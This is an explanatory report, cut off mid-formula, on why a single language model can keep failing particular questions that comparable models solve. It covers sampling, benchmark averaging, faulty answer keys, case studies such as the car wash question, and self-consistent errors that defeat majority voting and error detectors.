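# Problems that one language model keeps getting wrong while others solve them

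## What counts as an isolated failure

An isolated failure is a question that one language model gets wrong on nearly every attempt, even though it answers similar questions correctly and other models of about the same strength get this one right. A language model is a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An isolated failure is an exception to the expectation that a model will miss hard questions and answer easy ones, and that a stronger model will fail less often on every kind of question.

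Isolated failures matter in practice because people choose models largely by their average test scores, and a user can't tell from an average whether a model will fail on the one question that matters to them. They can't tell from the answer either, since a wrong answer usually reads as confidently as a right one. A user who checks by asking again will most likely get another wrong answer.

### Why the same model gives different answers

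An *item* is a test question or problem with an agreed correct answer. A *run* is one attempt by a model at an item, in a fresh session without access to earlier attempts. Two runs of the same model on the same item often differ because of how the model produces text.

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called *sampling*. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely draw near the start of a calculation can change the rest of it.

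A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. As a beginners' guide from the University of New Mexico explains, the program divides each raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. With raw scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a 73% chance. Halving the temperature raises this to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. Temperature 0 means, by convention, that the program always takes the likeliest token.

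At temperature 0, every run should give the same output, but in practice runs often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to changes in server load. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can decide between two tokens that are nearly tied, so the text a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

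Some developers have also removed the temperature setting. Anthropic tells customers to leave it out of their requests in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anyone who wants to know how a model does on an item has to run the item many times and count the correct answers.

### What a reasoning model does first

The strongest current models are *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* says that its Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop approaches that don't work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says the working can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. An *effort* setting controls how much of this working the model does.

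Longer reasoning involves more sampled tokens, so there are more places where two runs can diverge. Even without sampling, rounding differences in the first few tokens can grow into quite different chains of reasoning, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. It is therefore more surprising when a model fails run after run, because each time it had the chance to try other approaches and check its results. Outsiders can't read the raw reasoning to find out why it failed, because Anthropic shows users a summary at most and OpenAI's API does not return it.

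A *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version of a model. For example, OpenAI lists the name gpt-5.1 beside gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, where the date marks the snapshot. A claim about an isolated failure is a claim about one snapshot, because the next version may solve the item or fail a different one. Once a snapshot is retired, nobody outside the company that made it can repeat the finding. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down both of those names on 1 April 2027, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail.

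### What a benchmark score averages away

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with an *answer key*, the list of correct answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Accuracy treats all items equally, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out, so missing an easy item lowers the score as much as missing a very hard one.

A model that scores 90% on a thousand items has missed a hundred of them. Those may be the hundred hardest items, or scattered slips that would mostly fall on other items if the evaluator repeated the test, or they may include a handful that this model will miss every time and other models almost never miss. The score is the same in each case, and outsiders often can't tell which one applies because the results on single items aren't public. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many benchmarks,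 uses averages for this reason.

### The four conditions

A failure is isolated when four things hold together.

1. The answer is wrong. The model has to finish and commit itself to an answer. A refusal doesn't count, and neither does a blank. Reasoning models can produce blanks because their working counts towards the limit on output: a run may use up its whole allowance and stop before any visible text appears. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out, to prevent this. An item that needs long working could come back blank on every run, and a bigger allowance might be all it takes to fix it. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, object that a single accuracy score mixes up whether a response got as far as a gradable answer with whether that answer was correct.

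2. The failure repeats across runs. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the word *cell* for the pairing of one model with one item, and *pass probability* for the chance p that the model succeeds there on any one run. The chance of ten failures in ten independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰. For an item that the model solves 80% of the time, this is about one in ten million. At 50% it is about one in a thousand, and at 20% it is still about one in nine. Ten straight failures therefore all but rule out an item that the model usually solves, while leaving open one that it solves now and then. The condition doesn't require the same wrong answer each time. Ten different wrong answers would satisfy it too.

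3. Comparable models usually solve the item. Comparable means similar in overall strength, and also tested in the same way, with the same wording and the same room to think. Default settings can spoil this without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 works at medium effort unless the user changes it, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high. An evaluator who leaves the setting alone has given one of them a head start. It also matters how many models succeed. If one model out of six solves an item, the odd one out is the model that succeeded, and the item is simply hard.

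4. The same model usually solves similar items. Otherwise the failure belongs to a whole kind of problem, and the model is just bad at that kind. This is the loosest of the four conditions, because "similar" depends on how finely one describes an item. Suppose that a model fails a puzzle about seating guests at a round table. If it solves other seating puzzles, the failure looks isolated. If it then turns out to fail every seating puzzle in which two guests share a name, the failure is a narrow weakness with many members, and the first puzzle was only the one that somebody happened to try. Probably no description settles the matter for good, so a claim of isolation should say which similar items the evaluator tried.

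### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and tidier than real ones. Three models each attempt four items, with ten runs per item. Items 1, 2 and 3 are seating puzzles with the same structure, and item 4 is a long counting problem. Each cell gives the number of correct runs. Every incorrect run ended in a definite wrong answer.

| | Item 1 (seating) | Item 2 (seating) | Item 3 (seating) | Item 4 (counting) | Correct runs | Average score |
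|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 of 40 | 20% |

Item 4 is hard. The three models together got it right in only one of thirty runs, so we can learn very little about model B from its ten failures there.

Model C is weak and fails most of its runs on every item, including the ones that A and B can solve, so its seven failures on item 3 need no separate explanation.

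Model A's single miss on item 2 is a bad run. It solved the puzzle in the other nine runs, and random variation in sampling is enough to explain the miss. If the evaluator had run each item only once and got that miss, the results would show A failing items 2 and 3, with no way to tell the two failures apart.

A's result on item 3 is the isolated failure. A got the puzzle wrong in all ten runs, while model B, which has the same average score, solved it eight times. Even the weak model C solved it three times. A also got the two similar puzzles right in nineteen of twenty runs. One comparable model is weak evidence, so a real investigation would need several, as well as more than two similar puzzles. Evaluators also have statistical tests to distinguish a real blind spot from a hard puzzle, a weak model or bad luck, but this table is too small for them.

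Ability and difficulty still can't fully explain the pattern. If success depended only on the model's ability and the item's difficulty, a model that is ahead of another on one item would be ahead on all of them, apart from some luck. But A is well ahead of C on items 1 and 2 and behind it on item 3. This report uses *specialization* to mean what remains after accounting for ability and difficulty, which is specific to that model on that item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it model–item interaction.

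A and B have the same average, so a leaderboard would show them as tied, but B's errors are spread across the seating puzzles while nearly all of A's are on item 3. A user can reduce scattered errors like B's by taking a *majority vote*, which here means asking ten times and keeping the most frequent answer. The vote gives B the right answer on all three seating puzzles, because the correct answer came up at least six times out of ten on each. It gives A the right answer on two. More runs are unlikely to help A with item 3, since a vote can only pick an answer that the model sometimes gives. A is therefore not a substitute for B for someone who needs item 3 solved.

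### Two impostors

A zero like A's can also turn up when the model has done nothing wrong.

If the answer key is wrong, a model that understands the item perfectly will fail it on every run. This looks like an isolated failure only if the other models agree with the faulty key, which can happen if they make the same mistake as the person who wrote it or if they saw the item and its key during training. Faulty keys tend to last because, as Land (2026) notes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, publishers freeze a benchmark's answers at release and later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included. Similarly, if an ambiguous question has two defensible answers and the key lists only one, a model that consistently reads the question the other way gets no credit.

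A grading mistake can also look like an isolated failure, when the key and the model's answer are both right but the grader fails to match them. Most grading is automatic, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) names two ways it goes wrong. The program may fail to find the final answer in the response, or it may not recognise that two expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, are equivalent. With the second fault, if the key is 1/2, a model that consistently writes decimals would fail every time, while one that writes fractions would pass. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a trade-off between requiring an exact match, which rejects correct paraphrases, and accepting any response that contains the key's wording, which lets some wrong answers through.

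*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid test questions into much the same categories: ambiguous question, incorrect key, and grading issue. Checking a single suspicious item takes little work. Someone able to solve it does so without looking at the key, then reads the model's output from each run instead of relying on the grader's marks.

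## Documented cases

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, checked how many of the errors models made on fifteen benchmarks were real. It tested the common belief that once models score around 95% on an old, easy benchmark, most of their remaining errors are the benchmark's fault. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the results don't describe current models, but few studies have examined individual failures as closely.

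### What remained after cleaning

The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if the question was sound but the key was wrong, and removed the question if it contradicted itself, lacked information or allowed several answers.

From a sample of 300 items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, reviewers removed 26 and corrected the answer key of one, which left 274. One of the removed problems begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The models averaged 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so about half of the apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark and the rest were real. Some faulty items may remain, because nobody inspected items on which every model agreed with the key.

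Many of the real errors were *shared errors*, meaning that two or more models gave the same wrong answer. In one GSM8K problem, a host invites 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost $2 each, so the host spends $24. Ten models answered $18, the result of taking off the quarter twice. In another problem, about the rising price of a bag of marbles, the correct answer was $92, but five models gave five different wrong answers, from 219 to 9,057.

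Vendrow and colleagues also found two odder patterns, and these come closer to an isolated failure.

**Rounding up an exact quotient.** A school has 67 classrooms of 66 students and needs buses with 6 seats each. That makes 4,422 students, and 4,422 / 6 is exactly 737. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did both calculations correctly. It then reasoned that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. Rounding up is right for most bus problems, but 737 is already a whole number. The model made the same mistake with dog food, turning exactly 5 bags into 6.

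The researchers noticed that both correct answers have few divisors, since 5 is prime and 737 is 11 × 67. To test whether this mattered, they generated new problems from templates. A typical one has n × k tourists and buses that hold k people each, so the answer is always n. They varied n from 3 to 300 and k from 3 to 9, and excluded cases where the model got the division itself wrong. The model rounded up more often when n had fewer divisors, and did so 20% of the time when n was prime, even though the division always comes out even. The model's average score would not have revealed this weakness.

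A 20% error rate is only a tendency and doesn't meet the second condition, because a majority vote over eleven runs would be wrong only about 1% of the time. But the 20% is an average over many different numbers, so the model could fail much more often on one particular problem. Showing that would take repeated runs of that problem.

**Naming the first event instead of the second.** This pattern began with an item from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The item is a history passage followed by a question about which of two events happened second, a Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. The treaty came second, but nine models chose the blockade, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most of the nine identified the order correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that the blockade came before the treaty and then gave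 the blockade as its answer.

The researchers had another model write 50 more passages with a clear order of events. They asked about each passage twice, swapping the order in which the question named the events, for a total of 100 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of them wrong. Random guessing would have got about half right, so these models were consistently answering a different question from the one asked. Many other models missed at least 25%, while some had no trouble. The median error rate on DROP as a whole was under 3%.

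This effect is much stronger than the rounding one. Whether it meets the fourth condition, that the model usually solves similar items, depends on what counts as similar. The blockade item looks like an exception among DROP questions, but it is typical of questions about what happened second, which the model generally gets wrong. The narrower description seems more useful, since a user who knows about the weakness can ask which event came later, or ask for both in order, and see whether that helps.

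### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Wunderlich, described a larger test by Opper, which sells access to many developers' models through a single gateway. Opper gains if customers believe that the choice of model matters, so its published record of every answer is better evidence than the accompanying commentary. Opper asked each of the 53 models the question ten times. Each time, the model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and had a field for its reasoning. Opper used no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually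 precede a user's message) and left all other settings at their defaults.

Five models correctly chose "drive" on all ten runs: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 chose "walk" every time. The remaining 15 gave mixed answers. GLM-5 and Grok-4-1 Reasoning scored highest in this group, with eight correct runs each, GPT-5 had seven, and the four lowest-scoring models had one each.

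Opper had first run each model only once, and 11 passed. Perplexity's Sonar passed that run but failed all ten of its later ones, while GLM-4.7 failed its first run and then passed six out of ten. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed twice, the second time with "EU" after its name, and passed four out of ten runs in one entry and two in the other, a gap that chance easily explains. Some of the 33 models with no correct runs would probably solve the question occasionally if they were run more times.

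The answer key is correct, but not everyone agrees with it on first reading. The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

#### Mostly a shared failure

Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure on the car wash problem is repeatable but, like most of these failures, not isolated. The model chose to walk in all ten of Opper's runs. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, moved the car wash to 100 metres and got the same result in all 20 runs. But seven other Claude models also failed all ten of Opper's runs, as did GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and every Llama and Mistral model on the list, so the case doesn't meet the third condition, that comparable models usually solve the item. Of the nine Claude models, only Opus 4.6 succeeded.

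In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to the stated distance, which keeps the model from applying its knowledge of a requirement.

Sonnet 4.5 does much better on similar questions than on the car wash question itself. Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday questions with a hidden requirement and ran each one ten times on 14 models. In one group, as in the car wash question, some object has to be at the destination. Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0% of its runs on that group right, close to the average of 61.5% for all the models. This type of question is hard for models in general. On the other groups, such as questions where the chosen tool can't do the job, the averages ran from 81.7% to 93.3%.

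#### When a pass means little

A model can answer a two-way choice correctly for a bad reason. In Opper's raw data, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite passed all ten runs, but in most of them it said that driving is more convenient or practical. It rarely mentioned the need to bring the car.

To test this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and flips the right answer. For example, changing a couch to a lamp might remove the need for a vehicle to move it. When the requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, after rounding, and GPT-5.4 scored 92%. When it didn't apply, Opus 4.6 still chose the more cautious option 18% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 31% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. A model's success on car wash questions can therefore come partly from a general tendency to choose the cautious option.

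The clearest example is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and read its exact probabilities. Li and colleagues compared seven open-weight models on six phrasings of the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving on every phrasing, while the other six always favoured walking. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and added a control question about going to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. GPT-OSS-120B only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. The need to bring the car shifted its preference by about as much as it did for some of the models that failed, but it had started closer to driving, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it understood the question better.

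In Opper's test, the same model answered correctly in one of ten runs. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two words straight after the prompt, before the model wrote anything, while Opper sampled answers with reasoning and used a distance of 50 metres. It isn't clear which difference matters most. Either result alone would be misleading about how this model compares with its peers.

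The wording around the question matters just as much. Jo tried six versions of the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs each. Giving the model a role left its pass rate at 0%. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised the rate to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed all 100 runs with those instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts, like those companies use in their products, it passed none of 20 runs with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Changing the prompt may take a model from never solving an item to always solving it, so any claim about the failure has to include the prompt.

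### One model against its peers

Models released later in 2026 split differently. Opper has since built AI Roundtable, a page where users can put a question to several models at once and compare their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose walking in four of five sessions on the car wash question.

- Opper's summary of one session has GPT-5.5 alone in arguing for walking, against Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.
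- In another Opper session GPT-5.5 was again outvoted three to one, this time with Claude Opus 4.7 on the panel.
- The vote was closer in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, where GPT-5.5 was one of two models out of four to choose walking. Opus 4.8 chose to drive.
- A further Opper panel split evenly, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for walking and Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 for driving.
- The exception is an Opper session in which GPT-5.5 chose to drive, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the lone dissenter.

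Opus 4.8 took part in three of these sessions and wrongly chose to drive each time. It is a strong model, and most of the other models in those sessions passed, so this looks much more like an isolated failure than anything in the February test.

The evidence is thin, however. A model that solved the question half the time would still fail at least four out of five runs about 19% of the time. The wording also varied a little between sessions, and so did the panel. The sessions aren't a random sample, because users chose to run them. It's also uncertain whether comparable models usually pass. The blogger chorrocks writes in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most models still fail the car wash test, including Claude and Gemini models.

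The fourth condition is also in doubt. On the wider set of trap questions that Wu and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.5 came second out of 12 models but avoided the trap only 45.5% of the time. Low scores are expected because they selected questions that a strong model had failed. Still, the result is not evidence that GPT-5.5 usually solves this kind of problem.

Another, simpler explanation could be that GPT-5.5 wasn't reasoning before it voted. If the Roundtable ran GPT-5.5 with little or no thinking and its rivals with more, the sessions compared settings as much as models. Running GPT-5.5 and several rivals ten or more times, with the same prompt and with thinking turned on, would largely settle the question. Until then, GPT-5.5 is a good candidate for an isolated failure, but not a confirmed case.

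### Differences between model families

A single question can't show whether models generally differ in what they miss. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 235 items meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In October 2025, students in a graduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, each had to propose five questions that leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers removed duplicates and items that were too easy for models or too hard for people, then tested 38 models. Nearly half of the items involve only text, and the rest involve pictures in the question or as the answer.

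Each model attempted every item with a text answer four times, at medium effort where that setting existed. The researchers reported each model's average accuracy and the share of items it solved at least once. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the share of items the model failed all four times, and any isolated failures must be among those items. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures for text-only items.

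| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Failed all four runs | Share of all failed runs that fall on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.8% | 84.3% | 15.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average accuracy of all the models on text, so its trouble with the car wash problem isn't a sign of general weakness. Its average is about five points higher than GPT-5.4's, but the share of items it failed on every run is no lower (10.2%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.4). That difference is only one item, which is too small to mean anything by itself. The net gain came from fewer failures on items that it got wrong only on some runs. If that pattern holds on larger tests, a rising average could obscure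 failures that persist.

Some of these stubborn items probably aren't real blind spots. A model that solves an item 20% of the time will still fail four runs in a row 41% of the time. Responses still missing after up to five retries counted as wrong, so a few failures may be missing responses rather than incorrect answers. The AI model that graded the answers agreed with human graders on 96.6% of a sample of text answers, but a few grading mistakes could matter when a model has only about ten stubborn items.

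Models from different developers did well on different types of items, and none came first on every type. Among the models that can read images, Gemini did better than GPT on tasks about objects, such as counting and spatial reasoning, while GPT did slightly better on abstract reasoning and on language and knowledge. DeepSeek-V4 did particularly well at manipulating characters in text, scoring 75%. GPT-OSS did about as well as the other text-only models in mathematics but worse in language and knowledge.

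These are differences in what a model tends to be good at, and they don't identify any item that one model fails and its peers solve. Some types are also very small, with as few as six questions. The students wrote most of their questions to defeat two particular chatbots, so the benchmark may overstate the weaknesses of those two and miss those of others. Santelmo and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the lack of a human baseline to confirm that the items are easy for people.

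A larger model doesn't always outperform a smaller one from the same family. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters scored 10 to 14 points below the 35-billion version on logical, arithmetic and geometric reasoning, and even the 397-billion version didn't outperform the 35-billion one on those tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a failure is isolated therefore has to compare the model with others that score about the same on that kind of problem, rather than choose peers by size.

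## When a model gives the same wrong answer every time

A model that fails an item ten times may give ten different wrong answers or the same one each time. The repeated answer is more likely to mislead users, because most people take repetition as a sign that an answer is right.

### Why repetition looks like evidence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through each question 40 times and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single answer at temperature 0 to 74.4%. The models in that study are obsolete, but the method is still common.

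A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while mistaken ones should reach different answers. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and the vote depends on it.

A vote over repeated runs can succeed even when most runs are wrong, as long as the errors are spread across different answers. Suppose a model gets an item right on 40% of its runs. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each comes up 10% of the time, and a vote over 41 runs nearly always picks the right answer. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong answer, the same vote picks the right answer only about 10% of the time.

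### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if the model gives the same wrong answer on every run, even if the wording differs. To test for this, they take the model's default answer, generated at temperature 0, and sample 15 more at temperature 0.5. A program compares the 16 answers in pairs and treats two as equivalent if each implies the other. The error is self-consistent if the default answer is wrong and all 15 others are equivalent to it. They count every other wrong default answer as an inconsistent error.

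For example, when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, the model kept saying aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake the researchers also found on blogs. It also kept answering "a new moon" instead of a full moon when asked which moon we see with the Earth between the Moon and the Sun.

A model that gives the same answer in fifteen runs may still occasionally give a different one, especially since the low temperature favours its most likely answer. The definition of a self-consistent error involves only one model, so such an error is an isolated failure only if comparable models solve the item.

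#### Larger models repeated errors just as often

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

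The counts don't show whether the same errors persisted at every model size. A larger model may have fixed some of the smaller model's repeated errors and started repeating others that the smaller model made only some of the time.

#### Why error detectors miss them

An error detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers usually rate detectors by *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

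These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on the model and on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement between runs. The detector groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p(k) log p(k), where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. If every answer falls in one group, the entropy is 0, which is the lowest risk score. Self-consistent errors therefore score as low as any correct answer, and lower than correct answers that the model doesn't give every time, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5.

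That failure is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The other rows are more informative, because those detectors don't count disagreements and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

A *probe* is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and Llama's answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Across four models and both datasets, adding the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, larger second models helped more, and a Llama model helped more than a Qwen model of similar size.

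A second model can help because it often doesn't share the error. Tan and colleagues put the overlap between two models at 9.6% in their May 2025 preprint. In the version they published that November, they replaced this figure with a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and five other models. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest overlap, consistently repeating 5.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA. The largest overlap was 28.7%, with the closely related Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ. These figures exclude questions that the other model got wrong in some other way, so they don't show how often it was right.

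### What later studies found

The models in that study date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering. Researchers have since examined agreement in newer models and across many more runs.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers by running each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 runs that gave the most common answer, and checked whether that answer was right.

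Agreement between runs was only weakly related to correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rise together perfectly). The full-size GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers on GPQA than its smaller versions, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

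The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which snapshots they used. Ding therefore reran 48 of the GPQA questions on known snapshots, with 20 runs each. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini version's (89% average agreement, compared with 82%), and each model's majority answer was correct on 48% of the questions. Some questions may also have faulty answer keys.

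Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its majority answer stayed with the same option, wherever it appeared, on only 35% of the questions. Ten runs that all end in "C" may therefore reflect a habit of choosing C. Reordering the options between runs is an easy way to check for this.

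A small test of Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 GPQA questions ten times each. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of the ten runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 36% of the time. Overall, its majority answers were 58% accurate, slightly below the 63% of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

#### When voting makes things worse

If a model's most common answer to an item is wrong, extra runs make that answer more certain to win the vote.

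In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, using 64 runs per question. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions had large gains of up to 70 points. Both models are small and old, and Llama barely beat the 25% expected from guessing, so these rates are weak evidence about strong models.

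Bahuguna also looked for a way to tell which questions to vote on, but high agreement didn't identify them. When at least three quarters of Qwen's runs agreed, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Picking the most confident run wouldn't have helped either, because runs that disagreed with Qwen's majority typically gave their own answer equally high odds, at hundreds of millions to one over the next option.

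#### Agreement in stronger models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about 91% of the finance questions correctly. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Sixty percent of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those errors the model gave the same wrong answer to all the variants.

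The 60% is less worrying given that about 90% of all answers were that consistent. According to the published counts, a consistent answer was wrong about 6% of the time and an inconsistent one about 34% of the time. Consistency was a useful sign of correctness here, but most of the errors were still in consistent answers. The 6% is far below the 48% that Ding found for GPT-4.1, mainly because these models were right much more often overall. How far a user can trust a consistent answer therefore depends on how accurate the model is on that kind of question.

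Unlike repeated runs, the design tests whether an error persists when the question is paraphrased and translated. An error that does isn't a reaction to the exact wording, so it is more deeply rooted than one that only persists when the same prompt is resampled. The design also counts each question several times, once for each kind of change, so a few questions the model keeps getting wrong can contribute many errors.

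#### Do the runs merely share a preference?

Because separate runs come from the same model, they may repeat a wrong answer that the model favours. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference would produce. For each batch of runs on a question, they used other batches to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated new runs by drawing answers independently at those rates, and compared the agreement with that in the actual runs.

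For five recent open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both GPQA and AIME. Each run behaved like a random draw from a fixed distribution made up mostly of one wrong answer. Running the model more times gives a better estimate of that distribution but doesn't change it.

For the GPT-4.1 data that Ding released, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59–78% on AIME. The rest may come from how the course participants collected the data, since their prompts varied, while the tests of the open-weight models followed one fixed procedure. The comparison can't separate the effects of the models from those of the procedures. It also doesn't explain where the preference comes from, that is, how different lines of reasoning reach the same answer.

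### Measuring how far errors concentrate

The definition of a self-consistent error is all or nothing: one different answer in 15 is enough to disqualify an error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a graded measure, the *collision index*. It is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's runs on an item are the same. If n runs are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

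C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)),

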